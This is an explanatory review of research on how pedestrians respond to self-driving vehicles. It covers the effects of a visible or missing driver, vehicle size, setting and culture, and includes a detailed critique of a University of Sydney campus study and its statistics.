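# How pedestrians react to self-driving vehicles: the effects of a visible driver, vehicle size, friendly looks, setting and culture

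## What does it mean for a pedestrian to trust or accept a self-driving vehicle?

A self-driving vehicle is one that can drive without a person controlling it. "Automated vehicle" and "autonomous vehicle" mean the same thing here. Some carry a safety operator who can take control. Others run with nobody in the driver's seat, and the best known of these are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers. Cars with partial automation, such as Teslas using the company's driver-assistance system, don't count as self-driving because a human driver must supervise them, though pedestrians do not always make the distinction.

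Unlike passengers, pedestrians don't choose to encounter a robotaxi. Some wave or stare, some wait until it has gone, and a few step out to make it brake. Researchers have studied whether these reactions depend on the vehicle (whether someone sits at the wheel, how large it is, and whether it looks friendly or is labelled as self-driving), how it drives, the street, and the people. Their findings depend a good deal on which reaction they measured and how they measured it.

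### How common driverless vehicles are

In early 2015, California still required a human operator in the driver's seat of every self-driving car on its public streets. In September 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state, or about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger, so a pedestrian will often meet a car with nobody in it.

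Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its service area covered 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest robotaxi operator and competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in self-driving mode in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese-language article on Baidu's results. Those totals include testing, and some of the vehicles carry staff. Apollo Go has vehicles with nobody at the wheel in Shenzhen and Dubai.

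### What pedestrians go by

Pedestrians can get most of the information they need from a vehicle's speed, its distance and whether it has begun to brake. Researchers call this implicit communication. Explicit communication means eye contact and gestures, which are lost when there is no driver. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) notes that pedestrians tend to rely on movement when they decide whether to cross. *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) cites supporting observations from ordinary traffic, in which only 3 to 4 per cent of pedestrians tried to signal to a driver. Signalling can be more common where priority is unclear. In a station car park in Leeds, pedestrians used hand gestures in 17 per cent of their encounters with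 vehicles.

Drivers stop more often for a pedestrian who stares at them, according to an experiment that Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues cite in *Ghost Driver*, a field study at Stanford University. They point out that looking at the driver both puts pressure on the driver to stop and lets the pedestrian check that the driver has noticed them. Software doesn't feel social pressure, but a pedestrian may still want some sign that the vehicle has detected them. Designers have tried to provide one with external displays that show lights, text, symbols or even a face.

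### Five outcomes that researchers often mix up

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A pedestrian's belief that the vehicle will detect them and behave safely | Questionnaires; sometimes gaze, or how close a person lets the vehicle come |
| Willingness to cross | Readiness to step out in front of an approaching vehicle | Accepted gaps; ratings after a video clip |
| Acceptance | Willingness to share streets and public space with self-driving vehicles | Questionnaires |
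| Emotion | What a person feels in the encounter, such as curiosity, unease or anger | Interviews; coded video |
| Hostility | Deliberate obstruction, abuse or damage aimed at a vehicle | Interviews; coded video; incident reports |

A pedestrian can trust a self-driving vehicle without accepting it. Suppose a man walks out in front of a moving robotaxi because he trusts its sensors completely and is certain it will stop. He crosses at a distance that would be reckless in front of a human driver. He would score high on both trust and willingness to cross, but he may be doing it because he enjoys making the car brake, and he may want it off his street.

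For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 residents of American cities with driverless vehicles. They heard of people who cut the vehicles off, slowed them down or crossed recklessly in front of them, and of others who had become more careful. Hulse traces a theoretical argument for expecting the bolder behaviour to the researcher Millard-Ball. If pedestrians believe that a vehicle will always give way, they will step out more often because doing so seems less risky. The general theory behind this, that people respond to safety measures by taking more risks, is contested. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that pedestrians who cross confidently in front of a self-driving vehicle approve of it.

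The outcomes can also separate in the opposite direction, with approval running ahead of trust. In an eye-tracking experiment in virtual reality, *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), 81.5 per cent of participants thought that self-driving vehicles improve safety and intended to use them. Only 36 per cent fully trusted the way the vehicles behave around others. (Intending to ride in one is not quite acceptance in the pedestrian's sense, either.)

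### Questionnaires

Deb and colleagues (2017) introduced the first widely used questionnaire for pedestrians in *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess pedestrian receptivity*. They gave 482 people in the United States 16 statements covering five ideas, which were attitude, social norms, trust, compatibility with existing traffic, and the effectiveness of the system. Statistically, the answers fell into three groups instead, which the researchers named safety, interaction (confidence about crossing in front of the vehicle) and compatibility. Two later teams tried the questionnaire in France. One found the original five groups, while the other found three groups that differed from the American ones. A "trust" score may therefore not mean the same thing in each of these studies.

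Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) present a newer questionnaire, the AVAQ-P, in *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*. They analysed answers from 136 people in Germany, who rated statements from 1 to 7 before and after watching short clips of a self-driving car. The questionnaire measures acceptance with two nearly identical statements, one saying that the respondent plans to share the road with automated vehicles and the other that they intend to. This wording comes from research on buyers and passengers, and it fits pedestrians poorly because they will share the road with these vehicles whether they intend to or not.

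The strongest predictor of that intention was performance expectancy, here the belief that automated traffic would make walking safer, easier and more pleasant. Its standardised coefficient was 0.29 before the clips and 0.37 after them, so someone one standard deviation higher on this belief scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on intention, other predictors being equal. The coefficients for social influence (whether people close to the respondent would approve) were 0.23 before and 0.28 after, and those for a liking for new technology were 0.25 and 0.27. Men and younger people also scored somewhat higher.

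The items that the researchers grouped as "trust" in this study included "I would intentionally step onto the road in front of an automated vehicle". Agreement counted as trust, although the statement also fits the man in the example above. Hardly anyone agreed (the average was 1.9 out of 7), and the final model left out the whole group of items. It kept two statements about expecting the vehicle to recognise the pedestrian and stop, which the researchers labelled "detection". Detection is very close to trust as defined here. Of the four beliefs and attitudes in the model, it had the weakest link to acceptance (0.19 before the clips and 0.14 after).

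In this sample, people's willingness to live alongside self-driving vehicles had more to do with what they hoped to gain than with whether they expected the vehicle to see them. This result is tentative because the sample was small and young, with an average age of 31.5, and the model missed two of the three standards of fit that the researchers had set.

*Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* describes a separate scale for trust alone. The scale is based on a survey of 436 pedestrians and is meant for people with little or no experience of the vehicles, so that other researchers can track how trust changes later.

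### Measuring what people do

The most common behavioural measure is the accepted gap, which is the distance or time to an approaching vehicle at which a pedestrian is still willing to cross. In the studies Hulse reviews, pedestrians rarely accept gaps shorter than two seconds in front of ordinary motor vehicles, and more often the gaps they accept are at least three seconds.

A gap of a given number of seconds is a longer distance when the vehicle is faster. Four seconds is about 11 metres at 2.78 metres per second and about 22 metres at twice that speed. In a Dutch virtual-reality experiment with those two speeds, more people crossed in front of the faster vehicle, but speed no longer predicted who crossed once the researchers measured the gap in metres. The participants seem to have judged by distance, which is risky because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop. This also means that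 we learn little from comparing two kinds of vehicle unless both approach at the same speed.

Pedestrians who accept a shorter gap to cross in front of a vehicle often trust it more, but not always. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of crossing in front of automated truck platoons, cites a Chinese survey of 589 people in which those with more trust were more willing to cross, and those who saw more risk were more inclined to wait. But Tran and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who recognised that a vehicle could drive itself reported more trust and were no more willing to cross. The experimenters suspected that these participants were thinking of a better, future vehicle when they answered the trust questions.

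Gaze is harder to interpret. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) reports an earlier experiment in which trust correlated strongly with where pedestrians looked, how close they came to a collision and how long they spent jaywalking. But a long look at a self-driving vehicle can mean either that the person is worried or that they have never seen one before and are looking for the driver.

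Video can show reactions that people may not report. Researchers film encounters and code the footage for hesitation, changes of pace or path, gestures and searching looks. At Stanford, seven researchers watched the recordings together. But researchers still have to interpret what they see, because footage of a pause doesn't show why the person paused.

### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers devised the hidden-driver, or "ghost driver", study to get around the legal and technical limits on self-driving cars at the time. Rothenbücher and colleagues built a car-seat costume from wire mesh, papier-mâché and a seat cover, with see-through black fabric around the head. The driver sat inside it, dressed in black, and steered by the bottom of the wheel. The car was a Volkswagen e-Golf with exterior sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers. A coordinator watched for approaching pedestrians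 and radioed the driver when to set off so that the car and pedestrian would reach the crossing together. Interviewers then spoke to willing pedestrians, starting with open questions to avoid revealing the hidden driver.

Researchers filmed 67 people and interviewed 30 of them. Of those 30, 24 saw no driver and 26 thought the car was driving itself. Most pedestrians crossed much as usual.

The method is valuable because people encounter a real car on a real street without knowing they are in an experiment. But the Stanford study was limited by its location, a Silicon Valley campus where many passers-by probably knew about the technology and liked it. A driverless car was also a novelty in 2015, and people who enjoyed the encounter may have been more willing to stop for an interview. The car had stickers and sensors as well as an empty-looking seat, and the team did not test it with a visible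 driver for comparison, so the results cannot separate the effect of the missing driver from the effect of the stickers and sensors. In addition, a person was still driving, so pedestrians were reacting to a human's imitation of how a self-driving car moves.

In virtual reality, unlike on a street, researchers can show each participant the same vehicle at the same speed, change only its size or its driver, and put nobody in danger. But the absence of danger changes behaviour. In a review of 31 experiments, Tran and colleagues found that people in a headset take more risks, overestimate vehicle speeds and step out with less time to spare. Differences between two conditions in the same experiment are therefore more believable than the absolute distances. The scenes are also very simple, and in 29 of the 31 experiments participants dealt with one vehicle at a time and no other pedestrians. In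 five, the vehicle slowed down on every trial, which may have taught people that it always would.

Video studies cost even less to run, and people can take part from home. In the AVAQ-P study, each respondent watched 12 clips of about ten seconds, filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint in a shared space (a street or square where vehicles and pedestrians mix, without kerbs or lanes). The screen went black when the car was 11 metres away, and respondents then rated how willing they were to cross. These ratings record what people said they would be willing to do while watching a video, rather than how they behaved in the street.

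Surveys without video require respondents to imagine even more. People often predict their own behaviour badly, a problem known as hypothetical bias, so Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed only people who regularly encountered driverless vehicles. Such interviews are good for finding behaviour that no experimenter would have thought to stage, but they give little indication of how common it is. Nine of the 52 participants came through a Reddit forum for self-driving-car enthusiasts or through its members' friends, and the sample included drivers and cyclists as well as pedestrians.

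The remaining option is to watch people around vehicles that actually drive themselves. Hulse observed people around shuttle pods in a shared space in London and also surveyed 267 people about imagined encounters, so that what people say could be compared with what others do. There are still few studies like this. Many trials with real vehicles have also had to keep a safety operator aboard, so pedestrians could often see a person in the vehicle.

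## How did pedestrians treat a small self-driving test car with a person at the wheel?

Between March 2018 and April 2019, engineers at the University of Sydney drove a small electric car around their campus about once a week and filmed its surroundings. The car was built to drive itself, but a person drove it on these trips. In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space*, Wang, Hespanhol and colleagues (2022) examined how pedestrians in the footage reacted. They counted 304 interactions and saw no hostility in any of them.

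In trials elsewhere, people had blocked vehicles, abused them and thrown rocks at them. The researchers suggested that Sydney was different because the car had a driver and looked small and friendly, and because the campus and local culture were favourable. These are sensible guesses, but the study was not designed to test them.

### The car and the campus

The engineers had collected the footage for other purposes. For example, *Long-term map maintenance pipeline for autonomous vehicles* (2020) uses the same recordings to keep a self-driving car's map up to date as buildings go up and come down. For that kind of work, the car carried six cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. This equipment and some labels on the outside made it look like a golf cart being used for an experiment.

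The weekly route included ordinary roads and three shared spaces. Two were outdoors (Eastern Avenue and the Quadrangle) and the third was an underground car park. Besides getting to class, people used the outdoor spaces to chat, drink coffee, take photographs and hand out flyers, and vendors occasionally set up there for events. Few vehicles came through.

In these spaces the car moved at about 7.6 km/h, the pace of a slow jog. The driver steered and slowed to keep a suitable distance from people and stopped only when someone was in the way. The driver used the horn and communicated with pedestrians as little as possible, to avoid disturbing the place. The 52 drives produced about 5.6 hours of video from the shared spaces, or six to seven minutes per drive.

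Wang and colleagues counted an interaction whenever one person, or several people acting together, visibly reacted to the car. They left out anyone who walked past without reacting, so their percentages are shares of the reactions and don't show what share of all passers-by stared or smiled.

The lead author coded all the footage, and the four researchers met twice to watch sample scenes and settle the categories. This is a reasonable way to explore new material, but with only one coder, the study could not measure how often a second person would have classified a scene differently.

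### What people did

Of the 304 interactions, 249 took place on Eastern Avenue, 49 in the Quadrangle and 6 in the car park. The main reactions are listed below, and some overlap because a person could smile while stepping aside.

| Reaction | Interactions | Share of all 304 |
|---|---|---|
| Gazed at the car | 128 | 42% |
| Changed path | 108 | 36% |
| Made way while standing near it | 40 | 13% |
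| Smiled | 27 | 9% |
| Alerted a companion | 25 | 8% |
| Stopped and let it pass | 22 | 7% |
| Nodded | 3 | 1% |
| Apologised | 3 | 1% |
| Directed other people out of its way | 2 | 1% |

People mostly looked at the car or moved out of its way. Of the 108 who changed path, 69 were walking towards the car and 32 were walking ahead of it. Gestures were rare, as they are on ordinary roads.

The researchers describe the gazing as curious. They counted someone as gazing if they kept their head or body turned towards the car, or looked away and back several times. Curiosity is a likely motive, since a golf cart covered in sensors is unusual in a pedestrian area, but people can also stare because they are worried. The motive is clearer in two interactions, where people discussed the car with each other while smiling or pointing at it.

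A few people went out of their way to help. In one scene, six people playing with a ball were taking up much of the space in front of the car. One of them noticed it, crossed his hands in front of his chest to stop the game, moved everybody aside and waved the car through. In another, a wheelchair user and two helpers were blocking the narrow entrance to Eastern Avenue without realising the car was there. The car waited two and a half minutes until an elderly woman saw the problem and asked them to move. She watched the car go through, then smiled and nodded at the driver.

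### Groups and people on their own

The researchers also tested whether people in groups reacted differently from people walking alone. Their published figures imply that 115 of the interactions involved groups and 189 involved lone pedestrians, which gives these rates:

| Reaction | Groups (115) | Alone (189) |
|---|---|---|
| Made way while standing near the car | 27 (23%) | 13 (7%) |
| Smiled | 15 (13%) | 12 (6%) |
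| Stopped and let it pass | 4 (3%) | 18 (10%) |

All three differences were statistically significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but only the difference in making way was clear-cut (p < 0.0005). The p-values for smiling and stopping were 0.047 and 0.049, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the five such tests the researchers ran.

The researchers recorded smiles from 13 per cent of groups and 6 per cent of people on their own, but this difference does not show that company makes people friendlier to the car. They counted a group as smiling even if only one member smiled. If each of two people has a 6 per cent chance of smiling, the chance that at least one of them smiles is about 12 per cent, close to the figure for groups.

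The difference in making way may also arise because this category covers people who were standing near the car, and people in groups probably stand around talking more often than people on their own. Someone walking alone is more likely to meet the car while crossing its path, and would naturally stop.

People in groups clearly passed on information. In 25 interactions, someone who had seen the car warned a companion who hadn't. Groups also tended to move together, and people split from their friends to get around the car in only two interactions.

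### People who had not noticed the car

The researchers picked out 40 interactions that were risky or held the car up. In three, people hesitated to cross in front of the car and eventually let it go first. In the other 37, about one in eight of all interactions, people seemed not to be paying attention to the car.

Twenty-nine of the 37 were looking at their phones or other devices, and most of these changed course abruptly when they noticed the car. Two others were arranging their belongings. One man who had been walking ahead of the car turned round and was startled to find it behind him. A schoolboy looking the other way stopped short when another man alerted him, and a small child ran out of the crowd and swerved in front of the car.

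Wang and colleagues describe the reactions overall as ordinary to positive. That describes how people treated the car more accurately than how they felt, since most of the inattentive people were startled. People reading their phones in a pedestrian area have some reason to be annoyed when a car appears beside them, but four of the people with phones smiled and one said sorry. The man who had been wandering in front of the car also apologised.

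Pedestrians who haven't noticed a car can look much the same on video as those deliberately ignoring it, so telling them apart takes some judgement. Three people stood with their backs to the car in a narrow path and held it up for thirty seconds. The researchers concluded that they hadn't noticed it, which is plausible because they moved quickly once they had. Sounding the horn would have helped to check this, but the driver was avoiding using it.

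### Why was nobody hostile?

In one sentence of their discussion, the researchers say only that the lack of hostility "could be due to" the factors they list, and the sources they cite there don't test this explanation. For the car's looks, they cite *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation* (Dey, Martens and colleagues, 2019), an experiment that measured willingness to cross rather than hostility. For the setting and culture, they cite work by Hoggenmueller and colleagues on a small robot that expresses emotions through coloured lights and movement. Wang, Hespanhol and Tomitsch (2021) report in *How Can Autonomous Vehicles Convey Emotions to Pedestrians?* that people's reading of the robot's emotions depended on the time and place, the interaction and their own background. That finding is only distantly related to whether people will attack a car.

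The larger problem is that none of the suggested causes varied. Every drive used the same small car with a driver in it, and every interaction took place on or near one campus. The results would be the same whether the driver alone kept people polite or the driver made no difference and students and staff at this university don't harass vehicles.

Researchers could isolate the effect of the driver by taking the same car along the same route and hiding the driver on alternate weeks. They could test size by swapping in a van, setting by taking the car somewhere less peaceful, and culture by repeating the study in another country, ideally on a similar campus. The Sydney team recorded what people did, what they had been doing beforehand and whether they were in a group, but had no information about anyone's cultural background, so they couldn't compare cultures within the sample either.

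The driver's presence makes even the friendly reactions hard to interpret. In four interactions, people were clearly responding to the driver. One waved, and three talked to the driver, including one who was giving away free baked goods. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the smiles and nods may have been for the vehicle, the driver or both. People smile at drivers who give way to them, so some of the 27 smiles may have had nothing to do with the car.

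We also don't know whether pedestrians thought the car was driving itself, because the Sydney researchers, unlike the Stanford team, did not interview them. Some may have noticed the sensors and labels and concluded it was automated, while others may have just seen a staff member driving a golf cart. The study is therefore good evidence about how people treat an unusual, slow vehicle with a driver, but much weaker evidence about how they treat self-driving vehicles.

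Other explanations are possible. The car was slow and its driver was considerate, which may matter more than how the car looked. It also came through only about once a week, so people had little time to get tired of it. The researchers also point out that a peaceful campus may have put people in a good mood and led them to assume the car was there for a good purpose. On a university campus, that would presumably be research.

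Some of the same researchers later studied this kind of encounter in virtual reality. In *From Passersby to Placemaking*, Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people a driverless pod approaching at 2 metres per second through a shared space the team had observed before. They changed only the pod's external display. When the pod's whole body pulsed with blue light, eight participants took this as urgent or as a demand to move, although the researchers had told them it would stop. So a vehicle can make a different impression even if its size, shape and surroundings stay the same. But this experiment doesn't distinguish between the explanations for the Sydney result because, like the Sydney study, it didn't vary the presence of a driver, the vehicle's size or the place.

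### How much can we learn from zero hostile acts?

Hostility could be fairly common and still not appear in 304 interactions. Suppose that each interaction independently has the same probability *p* of being hostile. The chance of seeing no hostility in *n* interactions is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a study of this size, that chance would be 22 per cent if the true rate were 0.5 per cent, and 74 per cent if it were 0.1 per cent.

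To get an upper bound, we can look for the rate at which the chance of seeing nothing falls to 5 per cent. This is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for trials in which no patient suffered a given side effect. For the Sydney study:

3/304 ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

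With 95 per cent confidence, the rate of hostility was below about 1 in 100 interactions. The car had about 54 interactions per hour in the shared spaces, so a rate of 1 per cent would mean a hostile act roughly every two hours. A company running a fleet in such places would consider that a serious problem, and this study can't rule it out.

The interactions were probably not independent, either. Those on the same drive shared the same weather, the same time of term and sometimes the same crowd. Many of the pedestrians were students and staff, who may have met the car repeatedly over the 14 months. A more cautious approach is to treat each drive as one observation:

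3/52 ≈ 0.058, or about 6 per cent.

This bounds a different quantity, the share of drives with at least one hostile act. The researchers' observations are compatible with hostile acts on up to one drive in 17. There were about six interactions per drive, so if each of those drives had only one hostile act, about 1 per cent of interactions would be hostile. If the acts came in clusters, for instance when a group of friends egged each other on, the rate per interaction could be higher.

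Both figures depend on the coder having noticed any hostility. According to the guide, reviewers should ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they interpret a zero, and this search had gaps. The researchers used only the three front-facing cameras, partly because no others were available for the first 23 weeks. The coder could therefore have missed someone who made a rude gesture or kicked the back of the car after it had passed. The map-maintenance paper lists the car's sensors and mentions no microphone, so the coder could easily have missed a muttered insult too. However, the cameras were well placed to record serious obstruction, which usually happens in front of a vehicle.

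A second calculation shows how large a study would have to be to test one of the explanations. Imagine that 1 per cent of interactions are hostile when there is a visible driver and 3 per cent when there isn't. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, which means that if the difference is real, they have an 80 per cent chance of getting a statistically significant result. The formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, adapted to compare two proportions, gives the number of interactions needed in each condition:

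*n* = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97] / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

The 1.960 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.842 to 80 per cent power. The square brackets hold the variances of the two proportions. *Statistical primer*, another guide to these calculations, uses a slightly different formula that gives 768. With 765 interactions in each condition, researchers would expect about 8 hostile acts with a driver and 23 without one.

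The Sydney study recorded 304 interactions, all with a visible driver, and no hostile acts. If the team had recorded another 304 with a hidden driver, they would have needed at least six hostile acts in that condition for the difference to be statistically significant. Recording 765 interactions in each condition would take about 28 hours of video from the shared spaces, or five years of weekly drives like these. Daily drives would be much faster, but the team would need more than 765 interactions per condition if those on the same drive tend to be similar.

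## Do pedestrians react differently when they see no driver?

The Sydney car always had a person at the wheel, so that study doesn't show how people would have treated it without one. Other researchers have hidden the driver, removed the driver from a virtual car or asked people to imagine an empty one. Pedestrians mostly cross in front of an apparently empty car as they would in front of any other, but they say they feel less safe. This is less surprising given how rarely people can see a driver through a windscreen.

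### An empty-looking car at Stanford

Rothenbücher and colleagues tested their car with the hidden driver at two places on the Stanford campus, filming 49 people at a crosswalk by a car park exit and 18 at a traffic circle, where they focused on cyclists. They called this a "breaching experiment", in which researchers break an everyday expectation and watch how people cope. They reasoned that a pedestrian and a driver normally look at each other and the driver shows whether he is giving way. If the driver seems to be missing, people might search the car for one, stare at the empty seat or ask others what is going on.

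Most people simply crossed. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided the car by walking around it. Both met it on the second day, when the driver deliberately drove worse, approaching faster, stopping later and briefly starting again just as the pedestrian was about to step out. Both looked for a driver to clear up the confusion. Others slowed down or paused when the car drove this way. One person told the interviewers they had waited to see what the car would do, started to cross, and stopped again when it seemed about to move.

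People were mostly curious and excited, and some took photographs or posted about the car on social media. Of the 13 interviewees who described its driving style, 12 used positive words such as "safe" and "smooth". Of the 22 who said whether the car had done what they expected, 19 said yes and one said no, comparing it to an "insecure driver". But some people who liked the car were also uneasy. They "kept an eye out while crossing" or wanted to be sure it wouldn't hit them. One said crossing had been riskier than it seemed because nobody was at the wheel, but added that there could be no human error either.

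The Stanford study shows only that most people can cross in front of an apparently empty car without difficulty. It had no visible-driver condition, so it can't show that people cross in the same way with and without a visible driver, although other researchers sometimes cite it as evidence of this. We also can't tell whether the two people who walked around the car did so because it looked empty or because it moved jerkily.

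### An attentive driver, a distracted driver and no driver

In *Will pedestrians cross the road before an automated vehicle?*, Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues (2021) put 20 people in Leeds into virtual-reality headsets at the edge of a simulated one-way street. Two cars approached at 30 km/h, either 3.5 or 5.5 seconds apart, and participants could cross between them if they felt safe. In half the trials the second car braked to a stop. Its driver looked straight ahead, looked sideways at a phone or was absent. Eighteen participants completed 108 trials each, and equipment failure limited the other two to 72.

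Afterwards, participants looked at pictures of the three driver conditions and rated how safe crossing would be and how much in control they would feel. The table combines these ratings with the crossing rates from an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues, 2019).

| | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | No driver |
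|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, all trials | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| Crossed when the car did not yield | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| Average delay before setting off | 0.88 s | 0.87 s | 0.82 s |
| Felt safety (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 3.02 | 3.98 |
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 5.61 | 4.55 | 5.03 |

The second row is the most informative, because everyone crossed when the car yielded. In that row, the driver made almost no difference, while shortening the gap from 5.5 to 3.5 seconds cut the odds of crossing by more than 90 per cent. A small effect of the driver is still possible. If the crossing rate is 70 per cent with an attentive driver, the range in the researchers' statistical model allows a rate of about 66 to 81 per cent with no driver.

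Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found that people left a smaller safety margin, measured as the time between the pedestrian reaching the far side and the car passing behind them, when there was no driver. It was 0.08 seconds shorter than with an attentive driver. But in trials where the car kept coming, the difference was only 0.01 seconds and no longer significant, while the shorter gap reduced the margin by 1.4 seconds. People set off sooner in front of a distracted driver according to the paper's abstract, but later according to its discussion. Either way, the difference was at most a tenth of a second.

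The ratings differ much more, although the published statistics make them look more certain than they are. The significance tests imply over 500 ratings per question, whereas 20 people rating three pictures can supply only 60. The researchers seem to have counted each person's answers several times. If we treat the 20 people as the sample, the gap of 1.7 points in felt safety between an attentive driver and no driver is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap of 0.6 points in sense of control is only 1.3 times its standard error. (This rough check ignores the fact that the same people rated every picture, which would usually make real differences easier to detect.)

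All 20 participants noticed that some cars had no driver, but eight did not feel that they were dealing with automated vehicles. The paper's text says that the other 12 crossed more often than these eight, but the figures in its table imply that they crossed less often, which is how *Wait or cross?* reports the result. With so few people in each group, a few cautious or bold individuals could account for the difference.

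Nuñez Velasco and colleagues reported a similar mismatch between behaviour and self-report in a hidden-driver test at Delft. People crossed in the same way whether or not they could see a driver, but most said they had behaved differently from usual.

### Fear of an imagined driverless car

People who only imagine the encounter say they would be less willing to cross in front of a driverless car. Winter, Rice and colleagues ran five online studies with 4,819 participants for *Assessing Pedestrians' Perceptions and Willingness to Interact with Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). In the first three, participants pictured themselves at a four-way junction without traffic lights, where a car had stopped at the stop sign and both they and the car needed to cross. The researchers told some participants that the car had a licensed human driver and others that it was driverless, then asked them to rate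 their willingness to cross from −2 to +2.

Americans were less willing to cross in front of the driverless car. Indian participants in the first study responded similarly to the two cars, so the researchers recruited only Americans for the next two studies, which had 396 and 408 participants. In both, the type of driver explained about 8 per cent of the variation in willingness that remained after allowing for gender. This is a moderate effect, considering that participants knew the car had already stopped.

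The researchers also wanted to know whether emotion explained the difference. They used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the driverless car into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable, such as fear:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how much the driverless car changes fear, and *b* is how much willingness to cross changes with each extra unit of fear when the type of car is held constant. If a driverless car makes people more afraid, and fear makes them less willing to cross, part of the car's effect on willingness comes from fear. The researchers recalculated the product of *a* and *b* in 10,000 random resamples of their data and treated this indirect effect as real if the resulting 95 per cent interval excluded zero.

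In the first of the two American studies, participants rated their general feelings. In the other, they looked at six faces showing anger, fear, happiness and other basic emotions, and rated how strongly they felt like each one. These are the intervals for the indirect effects:

| Emotion | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| General feeling | 0.01 to 0.46 | −0.13 to 0.27 |
| Fear | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
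| Happiness | 0.05 to 0.26 | No significant link |

Fear linked the driverless car to lower willingness to cross in both men and women. Happiness did so only in women, who felt happier about the car with a human driver. These results don't establish that women react more emotionally to driverless cars. A result can be significant for women and not for men even if the true effects are the same, and the men's and women's intervals for general feeling overlap a great deal. Women were less willing to cross overall, but the missing driver didn't lower their willingness significantly more than men's in either of the American studies.

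Mediation analysis also can't prove that fear came first. The researchers randomly assigned the type of car, so they can say that the description changed people's answers, but they did not randomly assign fear. Someone who decides not to cross may report more fear to match that decision, or another attitude, such as a dislike of new technology, may cause both. In the fifth study, wariness of new technology predicted willingness to cross, along with familiarity, a sense of fun and four of the emotions.

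The scenario may also have encouraged fear. The instructions printed "DRIVERLESS" in capitals, and participants had no moving car to judge. At Stanford, people could watch the car slow down, and many were delighted. But real vehicles can also make people uneasy. *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* describes an experiment in a Gothenburg parking garage, where people crossed in front of a real vehicle that they met both as a conventional car and as an apparently automated one. Winter and colleagues report that participants felt significantly less safe with the automated one.

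### Blacked-out windows

A driver can also be present but impossible to see. *Blinded windows and empty driver seats* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and colleagues, 2022) reports two large online experiments on how cyclists respond to this. Participants saw still images of a car about to cross a cycle path where the cyclist had priority, and chose whether to brake or keep pedalling. The car had a visible driver, an empty driver's seat or blacked-out windows. It was an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a "GO" sign on its roof.

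In the first experiment, with 1,260 people, neither blacked-out windows nor an empty driver's seat significantly changed how often people braked overall. Compared with a visible driver, blacked-out windows raised the share who braked by 0.9 percentage points and an empty seat lowered it by 0.7. Each 0.2-second reduction in the time before the car reached the cyclist's path raised the share by 6 points. For ordinary cars, however, people braked more often when the windows were blacked out than when a driver was visible.

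The researchers repeated the test with 1,086 people, some of whom had taken part before. This time blacked-out windows increased braking by 5 points, a significant difference. An empty seat also made people brake more often, unless the car displayed "GO".

The driver probably mattered more to the second group because their task was different. After each choice, they had to say whether the windows were blacked out and whether they had seen a driver, so they had a reason to look for one. They took over five seconds to respond in the reference condition, compared with just over one second in the first experiment. A cyclist approaching a junction expects no such questions and has much less time.

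The result for blacked-out windows is also weak evidence about driverless cars. An ordinary car has a driver, so people who brake for one with dark windows may be worrying about what sort of person is driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues point out that people associate tinted windows with antisocial and dangerous driving. An empty seat doesn't have that association. The participants were also choosing for an imaginary cyclist, who can brake and roll on, whereas a pedestrian at the kerb decides whether to start crossing.

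### How often do people notice the driver?

The small effects on behaviour are less surprising if people cross without knowing whether anyone is in the car. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of a car from 5 to 30 metres away in nine lighting conditions, including shade, glare and night. About 180 people judged whether there was a driver, and another group of the same size judged where the driver was looking.

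In 71 per cent of the answers about the driver, people said they couldn't see whether the car had one. At 25 metres this rose to about 90 per cent. The driver's gaze was even harder to see, with "can't see" making up 60 per cent of answers at 5 metres and 91 per cent at 15 metres. When people did say where the driver was looking, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

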